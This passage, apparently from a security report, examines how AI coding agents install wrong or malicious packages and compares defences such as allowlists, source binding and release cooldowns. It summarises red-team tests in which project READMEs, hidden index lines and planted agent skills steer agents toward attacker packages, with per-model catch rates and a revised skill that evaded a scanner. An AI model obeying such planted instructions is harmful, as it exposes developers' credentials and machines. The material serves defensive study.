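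A registered name can also belong to the wrong package when no attacker is involved. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names on PyPI that a research paper had listed as typical model inventions, and found all four registered. One of them, `tabula`, formats text tables and had its last release in November 2012. A model asked to extract tables from PDF files may suggest `pip install tabula`, but the developer needs `tabula-py`. Another, `haystack`, searches for data structures in a program's memory, while developers who build applications on language models want `haystack-ai`.

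An agent that read the package's page, instead of only confirming that the package exists, could have spotted both mistakes from the description and the release date. This works for accidents, where the page is accurate, but an attacker can copy the description of the package the developer wants and publish a new release the same day.

Existence checks also reject valid packages. Schipper collected every install command that his agents proposed in August 2026 and found 34 different package names across 135 sessions. Only one was missing from the registries, and it was a tool he had written himself and never published. His first script had also mistakenly picked up the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from the agents' prose, and all three were registered names. One developer's sample is weak evidence of how often these errors occur, but it shows that during ordinary work a lookup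 can reject a valid package or accept a word that was never meant as a package name.

### What agents catch without being asked

The studies above concern names that models produce. In June 2026, Bagmar and Saraf tested what agents do when a project's own files tell them to install bad packages. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses and seven models, counting Cursor's automatic mode, which chooses a model for each request, as one model. They asked every agent to read the files of a newly copied Python project, install its dependencies and import the main module to check that the setup worked. The request did not mention security.

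Each of the twelve scenarios placed one kind of problem in an ordinary-looking project. The most informative were these, with the untrusted registry in two versions:

- Lookalike name: the README usually leaves out or adds a hyphen or dot, as in `azurecore` for `azure-core`.
- Dependency confusion: the README adds a second server to supply an internal package. The server also offers version 99.0.0 of the testing tool `pytest`, which pip prefers to the real one.
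- Local registry: the README adds a server on the developer's own machine, which supplies a package that collects the names of environment variables.
- Public registry: the same package comes from a temporary public web address.
- Hidden index: a line inside `requirements.txt` adds the attacker's server, so the install command does not show it.
- Vulnerable version: `requirements.txt` asks for a version of a popular package with a published vulnerability.

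Bagmar and Saraf scored each run mainly by which packages the agent had installed at the end. They also checked whether the transcript reported the threat, because a package can be missing for an unrelated reason, such as a build error. They credited an agent with catching an attack only if it avoided or reported the problem before installation. For the misspelled and lookalike names, they scored the install command instead, because those names were unregistered and could not be installed. The table shows the number of runs in which each combination caught the attack.

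| Harness and model | Lookalike name (of 30) | Dependency confusion (of 10) | Local registry (of 10) | Public registry (of 10) | Hidden index (of 10) | Vulnerable version (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
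| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Cursor, automatic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every combination caught at least 29 of 30 obvious misspellings, such as `tranformers` for `transformers`, and every misspelling inside a manifest. However, agents did not catch the problem more reliably when there were more bad names. When a file contained 377 misspellings, some combinations caught the problem in all ten runs and others in none.

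Results for lookalike names varied much more, from 2 of 30 for Cursor to all 30 for Opus 4.8 in both harnesses. More capable models did not always do better, since Haiku beat Sonnet in Claude Code. These results measure the agents' attention better than the danger on PyPI, because PyPI's rule against names that differ only in hyphens or dots should stop an attacker from registering most of the lookalikes in this test.

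Untrusted sources are the larger problem. Only Opus 4.8 in Claude Code caught every attack of this kind in the table. Before refusing the local registry, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked the file and read the code that collected environment variables. In one failed run, Sonnet followed the README and reported that setup was complete. Bagmar and Saraf suggest, but did not test, that models miss these attacks because training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages but few about `--extra-index-url`, which companies routinely use for legitimate reasons. They also acknowledge that an agent can reasonably assume a server on the developer's own machine is a test copy of a registry, so failing to flag a public address is more serious.

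No agent refused a vulnerable version in any of the 270 runs. Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability after installation in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and in 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI, and the other combinations of model and tool never mentioned it. This failure is easier to excuse than the others because the developer had asked for the project's dependencies and the file specified those versions.

### The same model in another harness

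Bagmar and Saraf also gave Opus 4.8 the same project in two harnesses. It caught the local registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 in a larger repeat of the Copilot CLI test. They calculate that a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 9,000 experiments. With Sonnet 4.6 and the public registry, Copilot CLI did better, with 10 of 10 caught versus 0 of 10 in Claude Code.

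They attribute Claude Code's result to its pause for approval before each command, which gives the model a chance to reconsider, and Copilot CLI's result to a system prompt that warns about security. Neither explanation is firm, because the agents ran without a person present to approve anything and the two harnesses differ in more than these features. The experiment shows that the harness affects the result, but it doesn't identify which part of the harness is responsible.

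For a company that relies on the model, a test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and harness tested. A new harness can remove the protection even if the model stays the same. Providers also update hosted models without changing their names, as Bagmar and Saraf point out, so the protection can change without any action by the company. Newer models may well score higher than those of June 2026, but finding out would require testing each combination again.

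### Telling the model what to check

An easy remedy is to ask the agent to be careful. Bagmar and Saraf tried this with the three Codex models and the hidden index, in 15 runs at each of four levels of instruction. With no instruction, the agents caught none of the attacks. They caught 33% when asked generally to be careful about security, 87% when asked to verify names and sources, and 93% when told to report any `--extra-index-url` that pointed away from PyPI.

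The baseline of zero is probably too low, because the same models caught the hidden index in 9 of 30 runs in the main test, but the improvement is still large. However, the most specific instruction practically describes the attack, so the 93% is better evidence that the models can follow a rule than that they can judge a source. A fixed rule that searches for `--extra-index-url` would do the same job every time.

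None of these instructions helped with vulnerable versions, which the agents installed in every run. In a separate test, Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet 4.6 to compare each version with known vulnerabilities, and its refusals rose from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10. The model could evidently recognise the vulnerability but did not look for it until the instruction mentioned versions. A team that relies on prompts for protection therefore has to anticipate each kind of attack.

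In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package from the local registry in all ten runs. When the user then asked for a quick security review, Sonnet found the problem all ten times, but the package had already run.

### When the attacker addresses the model

All these defences assume that the model chooses a bad package only by mistake. An attacker can instead try to change how the model judges packages. *Trust Me, Import This* studies this attack, which it calls dependency steering, using agent skills. The attacker publishes a skill that looks useful but contains wording that leads the model to prefer the attacker's package. A developer installs the skill and later makes an ordinary request unrelated to the attack.

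The researchers tested five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The attacker's package appeared in 62 to 100% of the largest model's answers, depending on the task set, and in 21 to 36% of those from Phi-4-mini, the most resistant model. A skill written for one model often worked on others, so asking a second model to review the choice is weak protection if that model reads the same skill. The study measured packages in generated code and did not test commercial agents, which may be more resistant or may look up the package before installing it.

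Scanners helped only partly. The three that examine a skill's text without running it rated the malicious skills low risk at most, and only one of four tools that use language models or agents detected them. A commercial service that runs the skill in an isolated environment flagged all of them as malicious. After the researchers used that service's findings to revise a skill, the service lowered its verdict to "suspicious", but the revised skill also worked less often.

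An agent that investigates a package has the same problem, because the package's publisher wrote the description and README it reads. When the publisher is an attacker, reading more carefully exposes the model to more of the attacker's text. That text can't change the result of a fixed rule that uses only the release date or the source address.

### Where the model's judgement runs out

Even a very good detection rate leaves a gap when many agents meet the same attack. Suppose each agent catches a bad name in 29 of 30 cases, as GPT-5.5 did with lookalikes. If 50 agents encounter it independently, the chance that at least one installs the package is:

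1 − (29/30)^50 ≈ 82%

A developer can tolerate a 3% failure rate if each failure wastes only a few minutes on an invented package name. A company with passwords on the machine may not be able to, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

Restricting the model's output to real package names also has no effect on transitive dependencies, which make up most of a project's packages and whose names the model never writes. It doesn't stop compromised releases either, because the model writes the correct name for those. None of Bagmar and Saraf's twelve scenarios covers a malicious version of a genuine package on its usual registry. An agent would have to read the new code to catch one before anyone has reported it, as Opus did with the package from the local registry, and would have to repeat this for every package in the dependency tree at every update.

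A gate cannot choose the right package. A rule can establish that `tabula` comes from PyPI, is many years old and contains no known malware, but `tabula` is still the wrong package. The fixed check that Bagmar and Saraf built similarly missed the `data-utils` error message that every agent refused. With better models, therefore, fewer wrong packages reach the gate, and the gate interrupts legitimate work less often. The source, version and transitive dependencies still need a check that gives the same answer whichever model or harness made the request.

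## Allowing only approved packages and sources

A gate with an allowlist refuses any package that isn't on a list of approved packages or doesn't come from an approved source. It doesn't need to recognise invented names or judge whether a package is malicious. If a model invents `numpyfast`, the gate refuses it because nobody has approved a package with that name. Even if an attacker registers the name, the gate won't let the package through unless somebody approves it.

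An allowlist would have blocked any of the 25 registered names in Churilov's study that nobody had approved, whereas a registry lookup lets all 25 through. An allowlist also blocks an unapproved name whether the model invented it or copied it from a file, as with `react-codeshift`.

Nesbitt argues that an agent that needs only a company's own packages and a few vetted public ones should not be able to install arbitrary packages from npm or PyPI. Companies already restrict their automated build systems this way. He adds that agents can handle the inconvenience better than people. That may be true, but the developer waiting for the agent's work still loses time.

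### The decision, step by step

For each package, the gate needs the registry, the name, the version and, if the list uses hashes, the hash of the file. It then follows these steps:

1. Normalise the name by the registry's own rules. On PyPI, `Azure_Core` becomes `azure-core`, but `azurecore` remains a different name.
2. Check that the list approves the registry and, if the name has a scope, that it approves the scope on that registry.
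3. Look up the name among the entries for that registry.
4. Check the version or hash, if the entry specifies one.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for every transitive dependency.
6. Install only if every package passes. Otherwise install nothing, report which package failed and open a request for approval.

A list check that doesn't first convert package names to a standard form will miss some matches. *Mirror filtering* explains that Bandersnatch, a tool that copies PyPI to a private server, now converts names automatically, so `discord.PY` matches the entry `discord-py`. An older edition of its documentation told administrators to match capitals exactly. A missed match in an allowlist blocks a legitimate package, and someone soon complains, but in a list of banned packages it lets a banned package through, and nobody may notice.

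The fifth step has to run during dependency resolution, because the resolver may run a Python package's build code just to learn its dependencies. The gate must therefore approve each package before that code starts, without waiting for the complete dependency tree.

### What each kind of entry admits

An allowlist can cover whole registries, individual packages, particular versions or exact files. More specific entries let in fewer bad packages but take more work to maintain.

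| The list approves | Invented name registered on PyPI | Package from an attacker's server | Malicious new version of an approved package | Different file under an approved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | Admitted | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| Source and name | Refused | Refused | Admitted | Admitted |
| Source, name and version | Refused | Refused | Refused | Admitted |
| Source, name, version and hash | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

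A list of approved sources is short and covers the attacks that agents miss most often. Bagmar and Saraf propose that installers accept PyPI and the private registries a company has configured, and block any other server until a person confirms it. The list needs a few extra entries to avoid blocking ordinary work. For example, one of PyTorch's servers appears in more than 10,000 `requirements.txt` files on GitHub. Their pre-install hook, which includes a source check, caught the local registry, hidden index and dependency confusion attacks, but they tested it only on attacks they had built it to catch.

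An entry can also approve a group of names, such as an npm scope or all names that begin with `torch`. This is safe only if outsiders cannot publish under the prefix, as with npm scopes. An entry that approved `torch*` from PyPI would admit any package that a stranger published under an unclaimed name beginning with `torch`.

Approving a package by name also approves every future version, including a compromised release such as LiteLLM's. Approving only specific versions would have stopped that release, but it also holds back security fixes until somebody approves them. A company can approve new versions automatically after a waiting period, which reduces the work but brings back some of the risk.

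When a gate approves files by hash, it doesn't matter which server later supplies them. But *PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023), a proposal to change how Python installers choose between servers, points out that the choice of server still matters when the hash is first recorded. Few people check a file by hand before recording its hash. Usually a tool downloads whatever the installer would have chosen and records the hash automatically. If the tool downloaded the wrong package, the gate will admit that package every time.

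### How an installer picks the wrong source

In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan disclosed that he had used dependency confusion to run his own code inside large companies. Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021) reports that he breached 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Tesla, and earned $130,000 in bug bounties.

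Suppose a company keeps version 1.4 of a package called `billing-utils` in its private registry, and an attacker publishes version 99.0 on PyPI. Developers who use `--extra-index-url` get the attacker's package, because pip prefers the higher version, as Willison (2021) noted. The attacker needs to know the internal name but doesn't need access to the private registry.

Many companies configure their systems to look in the private registry first and turn to the public one only if the package isn't there, according to SLSA (2024), a project that publishes supply chain security guidelines. That order prevents a public package from replacing an internal one just by having a higher version number. But if someone deletes an internal package or misspells its name, the installer goes on to the public registry, where an attacker may have registered that name.

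The `torchtriton` attack reached people who had never typed the package's name. PyTorch's nightly (early test) builds depended on `torchtriton`, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Users installed from both that server and PyPI, where nobody had registered the name until an attacker did in December 2022. According to PyTorch, people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December received the attacker's package. A program in the package stole SSH keys and collected environment variables and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. The program ran only when someone's code imported `triton`, which PyTorch does not do by default. The attack did not affect the stable version of PyTorch.

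PyTorch attributes the mix-up to PyPI taking precedence over other servers, but Stufft says pip pools the files from all the servers and picks the best match, wherever it came from. Either way, a gate that checked only the package the user typed would have missed the attack, because the user asked for `torch`. A list of approved names without sources would also have missed it, because the nightly build did need a package called `torchtriton`.

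### Binding each name to one source

Stufft attributes dependency confusion to package names that don't specify a registry. Each registry has its own set of names, so `spam` could mean `pypi.org:spam` or `example.com:spam`. Source binding removes this ambiguity by recording which registry may supply each name. In one example from his proposal, the installer takes packages whose names begin with `torch` only from PyTorch's server and all others from PyPI. An installer following this rule would not have installed `torchtriton` from PyPI, however high its version number.

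NuGet, the package manager for Microsoft's .NET platform, has built-in rules for which sources each package may come from. Microsoft's *Package Source Mapping* explains that once a project defines a mapping, every package, including transitive dependencies, must match a pattern. If several patterns match, NuGet uses the most specific one, so a rule for `NuGet.Common` overrides a rule for `*`, which matches everything. However, NuGet ignores the rules for any package already in the machine's shared package folder, so a package that an agent installed for one project could bypass another project's rules. Microsoft recommends a separate folder for each repository.

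Other package managers rank the servers instead. By default, uv takes a package only from the first server that has it, as Astral's *Package indexes* explains. If the company's registry comes first, uv installs its `billing-utils` 1.4 and ignores version 99.0 on PyPI. Composer, a package manager for PHP, has worked similarly since version 2.0, according to Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*.

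Stufft rejected ranking for pip because the installer would switch packages without warning if a higher-ranked server began to offer an unrelated package under the same name. He proposes that the installer stop with an error when two remote servers offer the same name, unless the user has chosen a source for that package or the registries' own records show that both copies belong to the same project. His proposal has provisional approval, which depends on working versions in PyPI, a second registry and pip.

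A company can also prevent outsiders from registering its internal names. GitHub's *Avoiding npm substitution attacks* (2021) recommends npm scopes for this purpose. Composer's main registry reserves the first part of a name, such as `my-company/`, for whoever first publishes under it, so one empty public package protects all of a company's internal names with that prefix. After the attack, PyTorch renamed its dependency to `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat.

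None of this limits which public packages an agent can install. A common NuGet setup binds a company's own package names to its private registry and takes everything else from the public one. If the agent invents a name that an attacker has registered in the public registry, the package still installs. To refuse public packages by default, the company must remove the rule that lets the public registry supply everything else. Microsoft (2021) gives an example in which the private registry is the default and the public one may supply only names that begin with `Microsoft.`. NuGet then looks for any other name only in the private registry, and the installation fails if the package isn't there.

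### Building the list into a registry

A company can enforce an allowlist by pointing every installer at its own registry. This can be a curated mirror, a copy of the approved part of a public registry. Bandersnatch can make such a copy of PyPI. Pulp Project's *Welcome to Pulp Python* describes a similar tool that saves a snapshot after every change, which an administrator can restore to undo a bad approval. A registry proxy instead fetches a package from the public registry when someone first requests it, if the policy allows this. Packagist sells a private registry in which an administrator can require manual approval for each new public package.

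AWS (2024) describes more detailed controls in CodeArtifact, Amazon's registry service. Administrators group packages by name and choose, for each group, whether staff can publish versions directly, whether versions can come from an external registry, and whether they can come from another of the company's repositories. In one AWS example, an administrator blocks direct publishing and external registries for `boto3`, Amazon's Python library for its cloud services. Developers can then install only the versions that someone has placed in an internal staging repository.

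These products block little until an administrator configures them. According to AWS's *Working with package groups in CodeArtifact*, the group containing all packages admits versions from every source by default. Bandersnatch's filters are also off by default. A company that keeps a private registry's default settings may therefore have a faster copy of the public registry but no allowlist.

The error code a registry returns for an unapproved package can also matter. If a company's registry returns 404 ("not found"), uv always tries the next server, and by default the last one it tries is PyPI. If the registry returns 403 ("forbidden"), uv stops by default. Making the company's registry the default is safer because it removes PyPI from the search. An agent with a shell could still change the setting back, so the company also has to block direct connections to public registries.

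Stufft rejected proxies as a general solution for Python because most users don't want to run a server just to install packages safely. This objection is weaker for a company that already runs a private registry.

### Distributions such as Debian

Linux distributions curate the packages they offer. A maintainer reviews a new version, updates the package definition and puts it through a build system before users can install it. Nesbitt contrasts this with npm and PyPI, where a new package becomes available worldwide within seconds of publication. Homebrew, a package manager used mainly on macOS, also requires review, with a maintainer merging a pull request after it passes automated tests.

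Debian adds a delay by sending uploads, even those from a compromised maintainer's account, to a branch called `unstable` first. They move to `testing` after two to ten days, and the `stable` branch has a separate release process. A package that an attacker registers on PyPI under an invented name doesn't enter Debian unless a maintainer decides to package it.

Nesbitt says that maintainers tend to notice an install script that secretly downloads further code, but he gives no detection rate, and better-hidden malware could pass. This review model is also hard for a single company to copy, because the company's reviews would benefit only itself, while a Debian maintainer's review benefits everyone who uses Debian.

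### Who approves the requests

The amount of work depends on how often agents ask for something new. Suppose a company's agents open 1,000 pull requests and add dependencies at the rate that Twist and Zhang found, and each package brings in about 1.7 transitive ones, as in Arafat's npm projects. The approvers would then have to consider about 210 packages:

1,000 × 0.013 × 6 × (1 + 1.7) ≈ 210

Reviewing these packages at 15 minutes each would take more than 50 hours. This estimate is rough and probably too high, since different projects need many of the same packages and the list would soon include them. But it counts each package only once, and a company that approves individual versions would have to review every update too.

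If nobody has time to review package requests, agents wait or approvers stop looking closely. If approvers accept every request, the allowlist only confirms that a package exists, and it adds a delay. An agent can write a plausible reason for needing even an attacker's package. A useful request form would show the package's age and publisher from the registry's records, and include an explanation of why no approved package will do.

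Some tools approve packages without human review. In Visual Studio, Microsoft's programming environment, installing a package can automatically add it and its dependencies to the source mapping. This is convenient for binding names to sources, but it would make an allowlist useless because installing a package would also approve it. Microsoft also offers a tool that generates the mapping from the packages a project already uses. A company could start its allowlist the same way to avoid a long initial approval queue, but this would also approve any bad packages already in use.

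Microsoft's and Packagist's guides give no figures for how often these controls refuse legitimate packages or how long approval takes. Bagmar and Saraf tested a different kind of gate by running their hook's name and source checks on the 1,000 most downloaded PyPI packages. The checks wrongly flagged five (0.5%), including `tomli`, whose name is one letter longer than `toml`. An allowlist's error rate depends on how many of the packages developers need are already on it. It could be close to zero for a team that has used the same libraries for years, and much higher for one that often starts new projects.

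### A refused package and its substitute

Suppose a developer asks an agent to extract tables from PDF files. The company's allowlist includes `camelot-py` and all its dependencies, with a note on what each package is for. A hook checks install commands, and a registry proxy checks every package that the installer requests.

1. The agent writes code for an invented package and runs `pip install tabula-pdf`.
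2. The hook finds no entry for `tabula-pdf` and blocks the command. Its message tells the agent that `camelot-py` is approved for PDF tables and explains how to request another package.
3. The agent runs `pip install camelot-py`. The proxy approves this package and each of its dependencies, such as `opencv-python-headless`, and pip installs them.
4. The agent rewrites its code to use Camelot's functions and runs the tests.

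The hook suggests the substitute but leaves the choice to the agent. If it instead installed the approved package with the most similar name, it might pick `tabulate`, which formats text tables and cannot read PDF files. If Camelot can't handle the developer's files, the agent can request `tabula-py`. The developer then has to wait for an answer or accept code the agent writes without a package.

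The company should also record the refused name. Nesbitt points out that failed installations show which names agents invent, and therefore which ones an attacker might register.

The result would have been worse if the agent had requested `tabula` and another team had already gotten it approved. The hook and the proxy would both have let it through, and the developer would have learned of the mistake only when the code failed to read a PDF.

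## Waiting before a new release or package can be installed

An allowlist that approves packages by name admits a malicious new version as soon as an attacker publishes it. A cooldown reduces this risk by refusing every version younger than a set age, commonly seven days. Because the cooldown doesn't examine the code, it protects users only if somebody else finds the malware and the registry removes it before the wait ends.

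### Woodruff's ten attacks

William Woodruff, who develops zizmor, a tool that checks build configurations for security problems, argued for cooldowns in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* in November 2025. He reasons that attackers may take weeks or months to turn a break-in into a malicious release, but once that release is public, somebody usually finds it within hours or days. Eight of the ten attacks he examined gave attackers a window of less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one of the ten.

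Woodruff called cooldowns "free, easy, and incredibly effective". In the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says they stop most of the conspicuous attacks on widely used packages but won't stop every attacker.

Ten attacks is a very small sample, as Woodruff acknowledged. Even if he had drawn them at random, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 49% and 94%. The sample also included only attacks that somebody had discovered and written about, which favours those noticed quickly.

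Some of the attacks didn't involve a package registry. A critical reply by insanitybit (2025), *on dependency cooldowns*, goes through nine incidents: xz, Ultralytics, tj-actions, chalk, Nx, rspack, num2words, Kong and web3.js. (Ultralytics came in two waves, which may be how Woodruff reached ten.) Kong was a container image, tj-actions was an add-on for GitHub's build service, and xz is a compression library that users mostly get from their Linux distribution, so a cooldown in npm or pip would not have applied to these three. The tj-actions attacker also pointed an existing version tag at new code, so projects that used the tag got the malware without a new version number to wait for.

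### How long malicious packages stay available

A larger set of cases supports Woodruff's figure for compromised releases. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, reconstructed 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed online for more than 2.5 days. A one-day cooldown would have stopped 36 of the 41 releases, and a seven-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, whose removal time is unknown.

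Releases from the same incident tend to disappear together, so it is safer to count incidents than releases. The five releases that a one-day wait would have missed came from two incidents, so the wait would have fully stopped ten of the 12 incidents. At least four of the incidents are also on Woodruff's list, and both analyses took their cases from public write-ups, so they share much of their evidence and a bias towards attacks that people noticed.

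Studies that include packages published under an attacker's own name report that malicious packages stayed available for much longer. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, malicious packages were available for a mean of 209 days and a median of 67 days before a public report. The longest case was `rpc-websocket`, which remained available for 1,216 days after an attacker took over an abandoned package. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) uncovered 339 malicious packages, and 20% of them had been available for more than 400 days.

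Those figures are old, and detection has improved. *IntelliRadar* (2024), a system that collects public reports of malicious packages, recorded about 4,500 npm packages and 549 PyPI packages on the day of their release. But some malicious packages still go undetected for years. *CHASE* (2026) describes a PyPI package that stole Amazon cloud credentials from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times. Popularity probably explains much of the difference in detection time, because a malicious version of a popular library reaches many users within minutes, and any of them may notice something wrong.

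For a cooldown to work, a malicious package must also become unavailable once someone discovers it. Developers usually download Go modules through a proxy that keeps its own copies. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) found that this proxy could still supply malicious modules after their GitHub repositories had disappeared. At least 1,577 had entered the proxy before disappearing from GitHub. A malicious module that stays in the proxy eventually passes any cooldown, even if someone has already identified it as malicious.

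### How an installer applies the wait

If a version was uploaded at time t, the current time is T and the required wait is d, the installer may use the version only when:

T − t ≥ d

The installer applies this test while it resolves dependencies:

1. It fetches the package's versions and their upload times from the registry.
2. It discards every version younger than d.
3. It picks the highest remaining version that fits the request.
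4. It reads which packages that version needs and repeats the steps for each of them.

Suppose version 2.3.0 of a library is 40 days old, and version 2.3.1, published five hours ago, adds a new dependency. With a seven-day cooldown, the installer picks 2.3.0 and doesn't request the new dependency. Attackers hid malware this way in March 2026, when malicious versions of axios added a dependency that installed a remote-access program (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026, *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*).

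A cooldown may not recheck versions that are already in a lockfile. Bundler, Ruby's package manager, lets these through so that existing projects keep working, according to Nesbitt. If the lockfile recorded a malicious version before the team turned on the cooldown, Bundler will keep installing it. Since version 11.1.3, pnpm, an alternative to npm, has rechecked the lockfile if the project has set its own cooldown, and it stops if a version is too new.

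The installer also needs a rule for when no version is old enough. A strict cooldown stops with an error, whereas a loose one installs a younger version. Santos-Grueiro explains that pnpm's built-in one-day cooldown is loose and, from version 11.1.3, becomes strict only when the project sets the value itself. Writing the default of 1,440 minutes into the configuration therefore makes the cooldown strict without changing its length.

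This difference is important for invented names. If an attacker registered a name ten minutes ago, every version is at most ten minutes old. pnpm's default cooldown finds no version old enough, so it installs the attacker's package anyway. It also installs an exact version published an hour ago if an agent requests it, because no other version matches the request. The default protects projects that accept a range of versions of an established package, but not those that install a brand-new name.

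### Which tools wait by default

The table below shows the situation in 2026, based on Nesbitt's survey and Santos-Grueiro's account of pnpm. For uv and pip, it shows when each began to accept a duration such as "seven days", since both accepted fixed dates earlier.

| Tool | Setting | Available since | Built-in wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | 10.16 (September 2025) | One day since 11.0.0, loose |
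| npm | `min-release-age` | 11.10.0 (February 2026) | None reported |
| Yarn | `npmMinimalAgeGate` | 4.10.0 (September 2025) | None reported |
| Bun | `minimumReleaseAge` | 1.3 (October 2025) | None reported |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | 0.9.17 (December 2025) | None reported |
| pip | `--uploaded-prior-to` | 26.1 (2026) | None reported |
| Poetry | `solver.min-release-age` | 2.4.0 | None reported |
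| Bundler | `cooldown` | 4.0.13 (June 2026) | None reported |
| Cargo | `-Zmin-publish-age` | Test builds only (August 2026) | None |
| Dependabot | `cooldown` | July 2025 | Three days since dependabot-core 0.390.0 |

A team whose tool is marked "none reported" should assume that it has to turn the cooldown on itself. Nesbitt found only open proposals for a cooldown in Go's own tools and in Composer, and no discussion of one for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager.

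Unlike the other tools in the table, Dependabot doesn't install packages for developers. It is GitHub's service for opening pull requests that update dependencies, and its cooldown delays only those pull requests. An agent that runs `npm install` in a shell still gets whatever npm's own settings allow. A cooldown on the package server applies whichever client requests the package. For example, the community-run Ruby server gem.coop offers package addresses that hold back new releases for 48 hours.

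Few projects chose a cooldown while it was optional. Tanaka and colleagues found that 135 of 1,462 popular GitHub repositories with Dependabot had adopted one by April 2026, and none had dropped it completely. Of the general delays these projects set, 64.3% were seven days. Warnings from tools such as zizmor prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions with a purely security-related motive. By default, zizmor flags any wait shorter than seven days, which probably explains some of the preference for that length.

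The settings are also easy to get wrong. Nesbitt counted at least fourteen names for the same feature. Tanaka and colleagues found a repository whose configuration contained `default: 4` where Dependabot expected `default-days: 4`. The file appeared to set a four-day cooldown, but Dependabot ignored the line and delayed nothing.

### Release age and package age

Every setting in the table measures release age, the time since a particular version appeared. A rule on package age measures the time since the first version under that name. People often confuse the two, and the names add to the confusion. GitHub announced Dependabot's cooldown as a "minimum package age", although it applies to each version separately.

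Suppose an attacker registered an invented name 30 days ago and uploaded the malware the same day. A seven-day cooldown admits the package, because its only version is 30 days old. A 90-day package-age rule refuses it. For a compromised release of a well-known library the results are reversed:

| What the agent requests | Strict seven-day cooldown | 90-day package-age rule |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious package registered an hour ago | Refuses | Refuses |
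| A malicious package registered 30 days ago | Admits | Refuses |
| A malicious package registered 120 days ago | Admits | Admits |
| A ten-year-old package with a malicious version from this morning | Refuses that version | Admits |

A company that worries about both slopsquatting and compromised releases therefore needs both rules. The package-age threshold has to be much longer, because an obscure package can go unnoticed for months. In the *Backstabber's Knife Collection* data, the median report came at 67 days, long after a seven-day wait would have ended but within a 90-day wait. Even 90 days is short for some attacks. The 25 invented names in Churilov's study that people had registered were up to seven months old in November 2026, and a 90-day rule would have refused only those registered after 9 August.

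A long threshold also blocks new libraries that developers have good reasons to use, so the rule needs a way to approve exceptions. The rule can't detect a change of owner either. `rpc-websocket` already had a history when the attacker took it over, and PyPI has a procedure for transferring unmaintained names to new owners.

Nesbitt's survey doesn't describe any setting based on package age. A company can enforce a minimum package age in a hook or registry proxy, because npm and PyPI publish the upload time of each version. The earliest upload time gives the package's approximate age, though the package will look younger than it is if its owner has deleted the first versions.

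### Attackers who wait

The programming blog Arrange Act Assert points out that an attacker can beat a three-day cooldown by planting malware and waiting a week. insanitybit objects more broadly that cooldowns worked against past attacks because those attackers expected their targets to update quickly, and that nobody knows what attackers would do if most targets updated slowly.

Waiting helps the attacker only if the malware stays hidden during the wait. Attackers can try to hide it by delaying its activation, as the security vendor Datadog warns. A commenter in the discussion of Woodruff's post suggested that malicious code could stay inactive until the usual cooldown has passed, so a scanner that runs the package on the first day would not detect it. Scanners can respond by faking the system clock, but attackers can then get the real time from the network.

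In a reply, the writer, apparently Woodruff, accepted that the figure of eight in ten described past attacks and might not hold for future ones, but would have considered a defence half as effective worthwhile. The writer added that attackers already want as much time as they can get. An attack through a popular package reaches more victims than one through an obscure package, but is discovered sooner.

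That trade-off applies much more strongly to compromised releases than to invented names. An attacker with a stolen account can lose it if the maintainer notices a release that nobody on the project made. An attacker who owns an invented name can upload a harmless version, lose nothing by waiting 90 days, and then add the malware. The cooldown still applies to the malicious version, so with both rules in force the attacker has to leave the malicious code in public view for at least a week.

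A malware check at the end of the wait adds some protection. Arrange Act Assert describes a tool that looks up the exact version in the public OSV database before installation and refuses it if the database lists it as malware. The check misses malware that the database does not yet list. *IntelliRadar* recorded 6,340 malicious npm packages more than 100 days before they appeared in the security company Snyk's database.

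### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that people who use cooldowns benefit by making unpaid testers of those who don't wait. When attackers hack the people who install a package early, somebody raises the alarm and the registry removes the package before the cautious users install it. If everyone waited, Paterson argues, the malware would do its damage a week later.

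Supporters reply that automated scanners can detect malware before anyone installs it. Security companies download new packages as they appear and have a commercial interest in being the first to report malware. A maintainer may also notice an unexpected release. In a forum discussion of Paterson's essay, one commenter compared cooldowns to a gradual rollout, in which each user chooses how early to receive a release. Some people will always install early, because they need a new feature or never change the settings.

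The disagreement is about how many attacks scanners would find before anyone installed the package. The same-day reports in *IntelliRadar* suggest that scanners catch many simple attacks. Santos-Grueiro's study shows when each package was removed, but not whether a scanner or a victim found it. The xz attack was discovered because a Debian user running the software noticed that SSH logins had become slower.

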